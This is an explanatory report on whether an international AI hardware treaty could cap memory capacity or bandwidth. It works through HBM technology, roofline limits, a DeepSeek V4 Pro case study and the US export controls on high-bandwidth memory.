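# Memory capacity and memory bandwidth as limited quantities in an AI hardware treaty

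## What memory does in an AI chip and what a cap would count

An AI chip has a processor that does the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Memory beside the processor holds the model's parameters (the numbers that training has adjusted) and the text or images the model is working on. The processor can only calculate with data that has reached it, so a chip's speed depends on its memory as well as its processor.

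An international agreement to limit AI hardware would need to specify what it counts. The usual candidate is arithmetic throughput, the number of operations a chip can do each second (FLOP/s). Memory could be counted instead or as well. No treaty in force caps the memory of AI chips, but there are a handful of proposals, some national export rules that mention memory, and calculations of what a cap would do.

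Memory capacity is how much data a chip's memory holds, in gigabytes (GB). Memory bandwidth is how much data moves between memory and processor each second, in terabytes per second (TB/s). NVIDIA lists 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s for the H100, a 2022 chip that the industry still uses as a yardstick. At that bandwidth, the H100 needs about 0.024 seconds to read its whole memory once, so it can do this roughly 42 times a second. Capacity determines the minimum hardware that can hold a model, as Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Bandwidth determines how many times a second the chip can read through that model.

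Processors have long improved faster than memory, a problem computer scientists have called the "memory wall" since 1994. According to Ma and Patterson of Google, the speed of NVIDIA's chips at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) explains that AI chips often sit idle while they wait for data. Moving data also takes far more energy than computing with it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that one 64-bit read from memory outside the processor takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation takes a few. These are order-of-magnitude values from an older generation of chips, but the gap is so wide that the exact figures hardly matter.

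### Inside a stack of high-bandwidth memory

Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a form of DRAM, which is the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer stacks several dies (single pieces of silicon circuitry) on top of one another and places the stack beside the processor in the same package. An AI chip has several of these stacks; the H100 has five.

*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how a memory stack is built and connected to the processor. Eight or twelve DRAM dies sit on a base die, a logic chip that handles traffic with the processor. Tiny vertical connections through the silicon carry power and signals between layers. More than 1,000 wires link a recent stack to the processor. That wiring is too dense for an ordinary circuit board, so the manufacturer mounts both on an interposer, a thin sheet with much finer wiring.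 The bandwidth comes from the number of wires, since each one runs at a fairly modest speed. Each stack has to sit against the processor's edge, and two of the four edges serve other connections, so space is short and manufacturers stack the dies higher.

Taller stacks are harder to manufacture. If each bond between layers succeeds 99% of the time, all eight bonds in a stack succeed about 92% of the time and all twelve about 89%, and real stacks do worse because small flaws add up. The vertical connections also take up area. Patel and colleagues compare two products from the Korean maker SK Hynix and find that the ordinary DRAM stores 85% more data per square millimetre than the HBM. A factory that switches a line to HBM therefore gets far fewer gigabytes from the same silicon.

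The table compares HBM with the other kinds of memory a chip designer could choose. The figures for HBM, server DRAM and LPDDR come from Ma and Patterson, who call their comparison a ballpark one. The SRAM figure comes from NVIDIA's H100 white paper.

| Memory | Example | Capacity and bandwidth | Main strength or weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | One HBM4 stack | 48 GB, 1,638 GB/s | Very high bandwidth; expensive and hard to make |
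| Server DRAM | One DDR5 module | 64 GB, 51 GB/s | Plenty of room, little bandwidth |
| LPDDR (phone memory) | One LPDDR5 module | 16 GB, 51 GB/s | Low power, little bandwidth per module |
| GDDR (graphics-card memory) | One memory chip | Less bandwidth per package than HBM | A narrow data path at a high clock rate |
| SRAM (on the processor die) | The H100's shared cache | 50 MB | Extremely fast, far too small for a large model |

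Memory systems with the same bandwidth can have very different capacities. Matching the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack would take about 32 DDR5 modules. Together they would hold some 2,000 GB, about 43 times what the stack holds, and draw about 385 watts, compared with the stack's 40. A cap on total DRAM capacity would therefore count the modules as about 43 times as much memory as the stack, while a cap on HBM alone would not count them.

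A treaty that limited the number of stacks would also loosen with every new product, because newer stacks hold more data and transfer it faster. Ma and Patterson give a bandwidth of 128 GB/s for a first-generation stack of 2013 and 2,048 GB/s for an HBM4 stack, and Micron, one of the makers, now advertises more than 2.8 TB/s for its own HBM4. The largest possible stack grew from 4 to 64 gibibytes over the same generations. Drafters would do better to limit capacity in gigabytes or bandwidth in terabytes per second.

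They would also have to decide which types of memory to count, because a limit that named only DRAM would not cover high-bandwidth flash. Ma and Patterson recommend research on this technology, which stacks flash dies (the storage in phones and memory cards) the way HBM stacks DRAM. By their estimate, one stack would hold 512 GB and match the read bandwidth of the HBM4 stack in the table, but each read would take thousands of nanoseconds, compared with 10 to 100 for HBM4. Flash wears out under repeated writing, so it could hold a finished model's parameters but not data that changes constantly.

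### The lower of two ceilings

Engineers estimate how fast a chip can do a given task with the roofline model, a rule with two ceilings. Patel and Singh write it as

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

where P is the chip's peak arithmetic throughput, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the task does for each byte it reads. Whichever ceiling is lower sets the limit. The two meet where I equals P divided by B, and *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calls that ratio the machine balance. Its example is an ordinary processor with 1 TFLOP/s (a trillion operations a second) and 50 GB/s, whose balance is 20 operations per byte.

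The H100's balance is much higher. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, but that assumes a feature that skips part of the work when many parameters are zero. Without it, the figure is 989 TFLOP/s. Dividing that by the chip's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s gives a balance of about 295 operations per byte. A task that does fewer operations on each byte it reads leaves some of the H100's arithmetic units idle.

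If a task does 1,000 operations per byte, the memory could support 3,350 TFLOP/s. That is more than the processor can deliver, so arithmetic is the limit and the task runs at up to 989 TFLOP/s. If a task does one operation per byte, the memory supports only 3.35 TFLOP/s, about a third of one percent of the processor's peak.

If a regulator halved such a chip's arithmetic speed, the first task would run at half speed and the second would be unaffected. If the regulator halved its memory bandwidth instead, the second task would run at half speed, but the first would still run at 989 TFLOP/s, because at 1,000 operations per byte the remaining bandwidth could support 1,675 TFLOP/s. A limit on only arithmetic or only bandwidth can therefore leave a large class of work almost unaffected.

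Real software falls short of these ceilings. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) applies the rule to language models. It divides the data a chip must read at each step by the advertised bandwidth to get the shortest possible time, then compares that with the measured time. A treaty that capped bandwidth would limit the maximum speed, but two parties with the same allowance could still get different amounts of work from it.

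### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Language models do both kinds of task. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the ones before it.

The difference in operations per byte comes from how often the chip uses a parameter after fetching it. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and processing one token uses it in one multiplication and one addition. In decode, the chip fetches the parameter and does only those two operations, which makes one operation per byte. In prefill, the chip can use the fetched parameter for every token in the prompt, so a 1,000-token prompt gives roughly 1,000 operations per byte. The two H100 calculations above are simplified versions of decode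 for a single user and prefill for a 1,000-token prompt.

At every step of decode, the chip reads the KV (key-value) cache as well as the model's parameters. The cache stores intermediate results for all the text so far, so that the model doesn't have to process the entire conversation again for each new token, and it grows with every token. If the parameters and cache together filled an H100's 80 GB of memory and the model had to read all of it at each step, the chip could take at most 42 steps a second, however fast its arithmetic, and each user would get at most 42 tokens a second. Some models read only part of their parameters for each token, which raises this limit.

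*FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode in Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, reads about 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. It also notes that prefill is getting closer to being limited by memory as designers build models that use fewer of their parameters for each token.

Operators can reduce the problem by batching, which means serving many users in the same step so that the chip fetches each parameter once for all of them. With a few hundred users in a batch, reading parameters on an H100 would come close to the chip's balance between computation and memory bandwidth. But each user still has a separate KV cache, and Patel and Singh conclude that bandwidth limits the KV cache part of decode at any batch size.

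Caps on memory and on arithmetic could each restrain both the training and the use of AI. Ma and Patterson liken prefill to training, because both process many tokens in parallel and are often limited by arithmetic speed. But much current training relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts and learns from the ones that score well. Generating attempts is decode, and Patel and colleagues describe inference (running a model to get answers) as a huge part of reinforcement learning, so a bandwidth cap would slow part of training too. How much it would slow training depends on inference's share of the whole training run, which none of these works measures.

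### Measures of a chip, and what they miss

US export law already has a measure of a chip's arithmetic performance, which does not include memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines total processing performance (TPP) as twice the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. Data sheets count a multiply-and-add as two operations, so TPP is the advertised TFLOP/s, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros, times the bit length. For the H100 at 16 bits, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its TPP is the same at 8 bits because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

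Researchers who compare whole fleets use a simpler unit, the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's or fleet's arithmetic throughput divided by that of one H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported a world total in this unit, based on a database of chip sales. Dividing memory bandwidth by that of one H100 gives an H100-bandwidth-equivalent.

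The two units can rank the same hardware differently. NVIDIA's H100 NVL, a version of the H100, has 835 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 3.9 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A thousand of them count as 844 H100-equivalents by arithmetic and 1,164 by bandwidth. IFP, a think tank in Washington, explains that the H100 and H200 carry the same processor die, but the H200 adds a sixth memory stack and uses newer HBM throughout. The two chips count the same by arithmetic, yet the H200 has 76% more memory and returns answers to users faster.

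That makes it harder to count memory from sales figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates the total bandwidth that chip makers have shipped by multiplying the number of chips by the bandwidth of each. Its sales data combines the H100 and H200 in one category, so Epoch has to estimate the share of each. The mix doesn't affect the total arithmetic performance, but counting memory accurately requires records that name the exact model of chip.

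### Why anyone would single out memory

One company makes the HBM stacks and another joins them to the processor in a later packaging step, so inspectors could in principle count stacks before they are built into finished chips. According to AI Frontiers, the memory accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip. *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026), a primer for the research organisation RAND, finds that only three companies produce HBM at a globally competitive scale and that the complex manufacturing steps are concentrated in a handful of facilities in East Asia.

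HBM is also scarce. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency, which says the shortage began in 2025 and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Epoch AI calculates that four chip designers (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the HBM supply by value in 2025. Rising prices are further evidence of scarcity. Ma and Patterson find that a gigabyte of HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while ordinary server memory had been getting cheaper until memory prices surged generally in 2026.

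Scarcity is the weakest of these reasons for a treaty. While HBM stacks are scarce, the market already rations them, and a cap set above what factories can make would change nothing. The shortage might also end before an agreement that took several years to negotiate came into force. It matters more that HBM is a distinct part made in few factories, because this affects whether anyone could check compliance and would still be true in a glut.

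### Four forms of cap

Arms-control specialists call the thing an agreement counts and caps a treaty-limited quantity. Nuclear arms treaties have counted launchers and warheads. An AI hardware treaty could cap memory capacity or memory bandwidth, and a cap on either could take four forms that differ a good deal in what they would restrain.

The narrowest cap is a ceiling per chip, which would forbid any chip with more than a set capacity or bandwidth. Inspectors could test one sample of each chip model without knowing how many exist, because the ceiling would not limit the number of chips. An owner limited to 40 GB chips could therefore spread an AI model over twice as many chips as it would need at 80 GB. Those chips would have to exchange many small messages and, as Ma and Patterson stress, decode is sensitive to the delay of each one. The ceiling would make large models slower and more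 expensive to run, but it would not prevent their use.

A ceiling per site would apply to the total memory in one data centre. A thousand H100s, for example, have 80 terabytes of capacity and 3,350 TB/s of bandwidth. The parties would have to agree on what a site is, because an operator could otherwise avoid the ceiling by moving half the chips to a nearby building. Different users' conversations can run in different cities, while a single large training run needs its chips in constant communication. A site ceiling would therefore restrict training more than answering users, even though memory is the tighter constraint for answering users.

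A limit on a state's total stock would cover all its sites, and the drafters would have to say whether it includes spare chips in storage and stacks not yet mounted beside a processor. It would start from an opening declaration of how much each party already holds. It would also need rules for broken parts. Patel and colleagues report that faulty HBM is the leading cause of failure in data-centre AI chips, so owners would regularly ask to replace stacks, and inspectors would want proof that the old ones no longer worked.

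Finally, parties could cap yearly production, or the yearly flow to a buyer. US export rules have a limit of the second kind, measured in arithmetic performance rather than memory. The February 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* lets exporters send a single final recipient chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million in a calendar year, about as much as 1,700 H100s. Inspectors could check a yearly memory cap at the few factories that make HBM, without entering a data centre. But a yearly cap allows the stock to grow until old chips are retired as fast as new ones arrive. If the parties allowed 100 petabytes a year and chips lasted five years, the stock would level off at 500 petabytes. Until the older chips wore out, it would also include everything the parties had bought before the agreement began.

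## Where memory is the limit: a mixture-of-experts model

A treaty that capped memory would make most sense if AI work ran short of memory before it ran short of arithmetic, and whether it does depends on the work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in preview in April 2026, is a good test case because anyone can download its parameters and the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives its dimensions.

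V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which stores many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Each of its 61 layers has 384 experts. A small component called the router picks six of them for each token, and one more expert handles every token. The model stores 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, on any one token. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2, stored 671 billion and used 37 billion. From V3.2 to V4 Pro, stored parameters grew 2.4-fold while parameters used per token grew 1.3-fold, so the need for memory capacity grew faster than the need for arithmetic per token.

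### Holding the model

The memory the parameters take up depends on how many bits the developer uses for each. DeepSeek's model card lists 4 bits for parameters in experts and 8 bits for most of the others. The software developer Simon Willison put the whole download at 865 GB in *DeepSeek V4* (2026). At 16 bits per parameter, it would have been about 3,200 GB. The August 2026 version is slightly larger, at 893 GB (Willison, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, 2026).

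Eleven H100s, with 80 GB each, could hold the 865 GB but would leave only 15 GB for users' conversations. Sixteen H100s (two servers of eight) have 1,280 GB and would leave 415 GB free.

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so one that did the same arithmetic per token as V4 Pro would have 49 billion parameters. In the same mix of formats, it would take up about 35 GB and fit on a single H100. A limit on arithmetic would apply equally to both models, even though V4 Pro needs about 25 times as much memory capacity.

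### Two ceilings on decode speed

At two operations for each parameter in use, V4 Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token. *MoE-CAP* (2025), which measures the efficiency of mixture-of-experts models, uses the same rule for the experts and adds separate terms for the router and for attention (the operation that relates a new token to the earlier ones).

A chip has to read about 35 GB of parameters to write one token for one user. Each expert in V4 Pro has three tables of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or 66 million parameters. Each token uses seven experts in each of 61 layers, or about 28 billion parameters, which take about 14 GB at half a byte each. The other 21 billion or so parameters in use take one byte each, or about 21 GB.

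That makes 2.8 operations per byte. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) gives about two as the typical figure for decode. At 8-bit precision the H100 can do 1,979 TFLOP/s, so its machine balance is about 590 operations per byte, roughly 200 times the ratio for this task.

The H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s would allow 96 tokens a second, while its arithmetic speed would allow about 20,000. Sixteen H100s that shared every read evenly and exchanged data instantly would give one user at most 1,500 tokens a second, with their arithmetic units busy about 0.5% of the time.

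A chip with much lower arithmetic throughput can do just as well at this task. Epoch AI lists Huawei's Ascend 950DT with about half the 8-bit arithmetic throughput of an H100 (1,000 TFLOP/s) but slightly more memory bandwidth (4 TB/s). On paper, the 950DT would generate 114 tokens a second for one user when running V4 Pro, 19% more than the H100. A treaty that counted H100-equivalents would count the 950DT as about half an H100.

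### Why batching helps less than it would in a dense model

Batching normally solves much of this problem. In a mixture-of-experts model, though, different users' tokens go to different experts. The chip has to read more experts as more users join the batch, until it is reading nearly the whole model at each step.

The table gives this calculation for V4 Pro on sixteen H100s. It assumes that tokens are routed to experts evenly and independently, and it omits the KV cache. The memory column shows the total tokens per second, across all users, that the chips' memory bandwidth would allow. The arithmetic ceiling is 323,000 tokens per second in every row.

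| Users served at once | Parameters read per step | Memory ceiling, all users | Memory ceiling, each user | Arithmetic in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 GB | 1,500 tokens/s | 1,500 tokens/s | 0.5% |
| 64 | 510 GB | 6,700 tokens/s | 104 tokens/s | 2% |
| 1,000 | 800 GB | 67,000 tokens/s | 67 tokens/s | 21% |
| 4,800 | 800 GB | 323,000 tokens/s | 67 tokens/s | 100% |

Going from one user to 64 raises total output only about fourfold. Memory and arithmetic limit the chips equally at around 4,800 users, compared with about 210 for a dense model with the same arithmetic per token. The second row fits the general claim in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that arithmetic units work at single-digit percentages of their peak during decode.

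Assuming that tokens use all experts evenly is a simplification. If users' tokens favoured the same experts, the chips would have less to read, but some would have more work than others.

### The KV cache and long conversations

The KV cache adds to the reading. In each layer it keeps two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, and it divides each list among several "heads", which are parallel copies of the attention operation. The standard formula for its size is

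bytes per token = 2 × L × H × D × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads in each layer, D the number of values in each head, and b the bytes per value. The 2 covers the key and the value.

A common arrangement has eight key-value heads with 128 values each, stored at 16 bits. With V4 Pro's 61 layers, the cache takes 2 × 61 × 8 × 128 × 2, or about 250,000, bytes per token. A conversation of a million tokens, the longest that V4 Pro accepts, would need 250 GB of cache, more than three H100s can hold. The 415 GB left over on sixteen H100s would fit only one such conversation. The chips would have to read 285 GB to write each new token, and that user's maximum speed would fall from 1,500 tokens a second to 188.

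DeepSeek avoided most of this memory use by compressing the cache. It reports that V4's cache at a million tokens is about 2% of the size it would be under this standard arrangement, or roughly 5 GB. The same 415 GB would then hold about 80 conversations of a million tokens each.

Capacity also affects how tightly bandwidth limits decode, because users' caches must fit in memory, which limits the batch size. Split among 4,800 users, 415 GB is 86 MB each, which holds only about 350 tokens (a few paragraphs) with the standard cache. An operator with longer conversations would have to serve fewer users at once, as in the upper rows of the table. With DeepSeek's compressed cache, the same 86 MB could hold around 17,000 tokens.

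Reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, make this worse. Patel and colleagues observe that contexts now regularly exceed hundreds of thousands of tokens and that some operators respond by serving fewer users per batch, at a higher cost per answer. They also say developers tend to enlarge their models, contexts and caches to fill whatever memory a new generation of chips provides, and to drop the memory-saving methods they had needed before. A cap on memory would therefore probably affect developers quickly, though they could go back to some of the old methods.

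### What measurements show for decode and prefill

Measurements on real chips support the general picture. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) compares how prefill and decode use the hardware. Prefill kept the arithmetic units much busier, while decode used more of the memory bandwidth. The paper concludes that arithmetic limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode.

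Patel and Singh add that with large batches, arithmetic can become the limit for the feed-forward layers, though not for reading the KV cache. In V4 Pro the feed-forward layers are the experts, so the table above shows how large a batch must be for arithmetic to become their limit.

The most direct test for prefill is a simulation in *SPAD* (2025), which varied the memory bandwidth of an H100 from 1 TB/s to 4 TB/s and kept everything else the same. Prefill time did not fall in proportion to the bandwidth, and *SPAD* concluded that prefill does not need as much bandwidth as the H100 has. The table supports this conclusion. The chips need about 4,800 tokens per step to use all their arithmetic on V4 Pro. In decode those tokens have to come from 4,800 different users, but in prefill they can come from a single prompt of 4,800 tokens or from several shorter prompts combined. Huawei has used the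 same reasoning to design a prefill chip with less bandwidth than its decode chip.

In the 2025 GPU measurements, decode took longer than prefill when inputs were short, but prefill took longer beyond a certain input length. One reason is that the arithmetic for attention in prefill grows with the square of the input length, unless the developer uses a form of attention that needs less arithmetic, as DeepSeek does. A service that reads long documents and returns short answers may therefore spend most of its time limited by arithmetic, while a service that writes long answers to short questions would be limited by memory bandwidth.

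### Pre-training

Pre-training is the first and usually largest part of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It processes many tokens at once, as prefill does. DeepSeek pre-trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, with up to 94.4 million in each step. The parameters take one byte each at this stage, so by the same calculation as before, an H100 would need about 10,000 tokens per step to use all its arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek's largest steps had thousands of times that many.

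*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates total arithmetic by counting six operations per token for each parameter in use, which covers the forward pass and the backward pass that works out how each parameter should change. This method gives V4 Pro 294 billion operations per token and about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for all of pre-training, not counting attention. Attention made up about 2% of the total in the Beam run and 22% in a worked example with ordinary attention over sequences of 8,192 tokens in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026).

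*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports pre-training language models on 128 H100s at 558 TFLOP/s per chip, 56% of the H100's 16-bit peak. The paper estimates that this was 70% of what the chip can reach in practice on large matrix multiplications. If memory had limited the arithmetic units as it does in decode, utilization would have been a few percent.

The Beam run did much worse, reaching 21% of the peak of NVIDIA's B300, or about 470 TFLOP/s per chip. The B300 is far newer than the H100 and has 2.3 times its peak, yet each B300 did less arithmetic per second in this run than each H100 did in the other. The two runs are too different for a fair comparison of the chips. Memory may have limited the Beam run, but the 21% doesn't show that it did, because slow communication between chips, uneven loads among experts and software overheads can also lower utilisation.

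A cap on capacity would restrict pre-training only weakly, because developers need so many chips for the arithmetic that they end up with far more memory than the model requires. If a developer trained V4 Pro on 10,000 H100s at the 558 TFLOP/s per chip reported in *Deep Ignorance*, pre-training would take about 20 days. The chips would have 800 TB of memory in total. If the training software kept a 32-bit master copy of each parameter and a 32-bit number to track its recent changes, it would need 8 bytes per parameter, or 12.8 TB in all, which is about one-sixtieth of the available memory.

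The developer can use that memory because the training software divides the model among many chips. A group of 200 H100s could hold one copy of the model in training, with 3.2 TB to spare for intermediate results. The 10,000 chips would hold 50 copies, each training on different text, and the software would combine their updates after each step. If a treaty limited every chip to 40 GB, the developer could form 25 groups of 400 chips instead, and the fleet would do the same arithmetic on the same amount of text.

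With smaller memories, more of the data has to travel between chips, which can slow training. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) describes software that lists the possible ways to divide a model's training among a given number of chips and estimates the arithmetic, memory and communication for each. A developer under a memory cap could run the same search with a lower memory limit. How much speed it would lose depends on the links between chips. DeepSeek calculates that 1 GB/s of link bandwidth for every 6.1 TFLOP/s of arithmetic is enough to keep the traffic between V4 Pro's experts from slowing the computation, so an H100 working at its 8-bit peak would need about 320 GB/s. A model spread over more chips would also have to send other data, which this figure leaves out.

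An operator can't spread out decode in this way, because each token of an answer depends on the one before. Adding groups of chips lets the operator answer more people, but each answer takes just as long.

### Reinforcement learning on long answers

Reinforcement learning mixes the two kinds of work. The model first writes its attempts, in a stage called rollout, which is mostly decode. The parameter update that follows is ordinary training.

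Several groups have measured how much of a step rollout takes up, and the answers vary widely:

- In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on four of NVIDIA's A40 chips, and rollout took at least half of the training time.
- In *EfficientRollout* (2026), rollout took between 58% and 71% of each step for a 7-billion-parameter model, with a mean of 64% over the first 20 steps.
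- *SortedRL* (2026) puts rollout at 70% of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens.
- The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements of 70%, 85% and, for long answers, more than 90%. Its authors' own measurements came out lower, at 49% for their basic workload and 58% for one with longer reasoning.

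These shares allow a rough estimate of each cap's effect, assuming that bandwidth limits all of rollout and arithmetic limits everything else. If rollout takes a share r of the step, halving the bandwidth makes the step 1 + r times as long, and halving the arithmetic makes it 2 − r times as long. At r = 0.5, either cap makes the step 1.5 times as long. At r = 0.9, which the survey reports for long answers, halving the bandwidth makes the step 1.9 times as long, and halving the arithmetic makes it only 1.1 times as long.

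Memory bandwidth does not limit all of rollout, because some of the time goes to waiting for a few very long answers. *EfficientRollout* reports a training step for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which 99% of the answers were complete within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. Most of the hardware had little to do for three-quarters of those 123 seconds. *APRIL* (2025), which proposes a remedy, found the same pattern in three sets of problems, where more than half of the answers ended within a few thousand tokens while a few ran almost to the maximum length.

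Here the effect of a bandwidth cap depends on whether it applies to a state's total or to each chip. A cap on the total would partly remove bandwidth that was idle anyway. A cap on each chip could slow down the one long answer that the rest of the step is waiting for, which would delay the whole step.

DeepSeek's choices suggest that both memory and communication slow rollout down. For rollouts, it ran V4's experts directly in the 4-bit format, partly to reduce the data that the chips had to load. It also rewrote the software so that chips calculate while they exchange data, which made speed-sensitive work such as rollouts up to 1.96 times as fast. At least part of the time this saved had been spent waiting for other chips, and a cap on memory bandwidth would not have lengthened that wait.

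These measurements cover only the reinforcement-learning part of training. A bandwidth cap would slow that part considerably, and the slowdown would grow as answers get longer.

### What each cap would slow down

The next table applies these results to a party with 10,000 H100s that wants to train and run V4 Pro. It compares a treaty that halves every chip's bandwidth with one that halves its arithmetic throughput. The decode row assumes groups of sixteen chips that each serve 1,000 users with short conversations. The prefill row assumes the operator combines enough prompts to fill each step. The reinforcement-learning row uses the 64% share from *EfficientRollout* and gives upper bounds.

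| Activity | No cap | Bandwidth halved | Arithmetic halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 days | About 20 days | 40 days |
| Prefill | 200 million tokens/s | 200 million tokens/s | 100 million tokens/s |
| Decode | 42 million tokens/s | 21 million tokens/s | 42 million tokens/s |
| One reinforcement-learning step | 1 | Up to 1.64 times as long | Up to 1.36 times as long |

A bandwidth cap would therefore mainly restrain the use of a finished model, especially for the long answers of reasoning models and multi-step AI agents. It would also restrain training that depends on such answers, but it would do little to stop a party from pre-training a larger model. A cap on arithmetic throughput would slow pre-training and the reading of long documents, but a party could lose half its arithmetic throughput and still generate answers for the same number of users.

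A cap on total memory capacity would limit how many copies of a large mixture-of-experts model a party could keep running and how many long conversations it could hold at once. It would also limit pre-training indirectly, because each H100 comes with 80 GB, so a cap on gigabytes also caps the number of H100s. But the party could weaken this second limit by choosing chips with less memory. With an allowance of 400 TB, it could run 5,000 H100s, or it could order 10,000 chips with the same processor and half the memory and pre-train V4 Pro in roughly half the time.

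## US export rules that already limit memory

US officials have already encountered the weakness of limiting only arithmetic performance. Since December 2024, they have added memory to their controls on sales to China three times, each time in a different form. These are national rules on what companies may sell, and China has not agreed to any of them. They are still useful to treaty drafters because officials had to define memory limits precisely enough for companies to follow and laboratories to test.

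### The December 2024 control on HBM stacks

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced a control on HBM as a separate part. The thresholds for finished AI chips were based on arithmetic performance, measured by TPP and performance density (TPP divided by the area of the processor die). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip above those thresholds could still buy HBM and mount it beside a Chinese processor. The Bureau wanted to make this harder, because Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM.

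The control applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which the rule calculates as

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack (mm²)

If the stack is already in its own package, the calculation uses the package's bandwidth and area. A company needs a licence to send HBM above the threshold to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial, unless the recipient belongs to a company based outside those countries.

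The control also covers HBM from South Korea, because US export law extends to many foreign goods made with US technology. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, classes it as a country-wide control, which means it applies to buyers throughout China, not only to blacklisted companies.

According to the Bureau, every HBM stack in production in December 2024 was above the threshold. Checking this requires the area of each stack. *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, assumes an area between 100 and 125 mm². The table applies that range to four generations of HBM.

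| Memory | Bandwidth per stack | Density at 125 mm² | Density at 100 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | About 310 GB/s | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| HBM2E | 461 GB/s | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| HBM3, as in the H100 | 670 GB/s | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 GB/s | 16 | 20 |

The HBM2 bandwidth is calculated from The Next Platform's density estimate of 3.1, assuming a 100 mm² stack. The HBM3 figure is the H100's total bandwidth divided by its five stacks. Newer stacks may be larger than the range allows for, which would lower their density, but an HBM4 stack would have to be larger than 1,000 mm² to fall below the threshold, which is more than today's lithography machines can print as a single die.

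The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* also allows some exports of older HBM without a licence if the density is below 3.3. On the estimates above, HBM2 is below that limit and HBM2E is not. The exception is much narrower than the general 3.3 ceiling for sales to China that The Next Platform describes. The exporter must be based in the United States or an allied country. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory without going through a distributor, and the memory must go straight to the factory that will package it. The finished chip must also stay below the arithmetic thresholds, with one temporary exemption.

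Under the exception, a packaging company that is American or from an allied country confirms in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent the result to the chip's designer. Any other packaging company must return the finished chips to the exporter, who compares the number of HBM units in them with the number sent out. A difference of more than 1% is a "red flag", and the exporter has to explain it before shipping anything more to that designer or factory. If the exporter can't explain it, the Bureau must receive a report within 60 days. On a shipment of 100,000 stacks, 1% is 1,000 stacks, enough for 200 H100s.

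### Why the Bureau chose density

The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that it limited bandwidth density, meaning bandwidth per unit of area, so that the control would still apply if a chip carried a larger number of smaller stacks. Under a limit of 500 GB/s per stack, a manufacturer could replace one 800 GB/s stack with two 400 GB/s stacks, each half the area. Both would pass, and the chip would have the same total bandwidth. A density limit that covered the large stack would also cover the small ones, because their density is the same.

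Bandwidth density also separates HBM from the memory in ordinary computers. A 100 mm² device has to deliver 200 GB/s to reach the threshold, about as much as four DDR5 server modules. A capacity threshold would not have separated them, because one low enough to cover an HBM4 stack would also have covered a server module.

Stacks have to sit against the edge of the processor, which limits how many fit, so a limit on density indirectly limits the bandwidth of a whole chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese AI chip, has eight stacks. Eight stacks of 125 mm² each would give a chip about 2,000 GB/s at just under 2 GB/s per mm², and about 3,300 GB/s at just under 3.3. The higher figure is almost exactly the bandwidth of an H100, and the density limit alone would permit it, so the exception's other conditions matter a good deal.

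A treaty could not use bandwidth density to limit memory capacity. Micron notes in a technical brief on HBM2E that four-die and eight-die stacks have the same bandwidth. If the dies are alike, the eight-die stack holds twice as much data on the same area, with the same bandwidth density.

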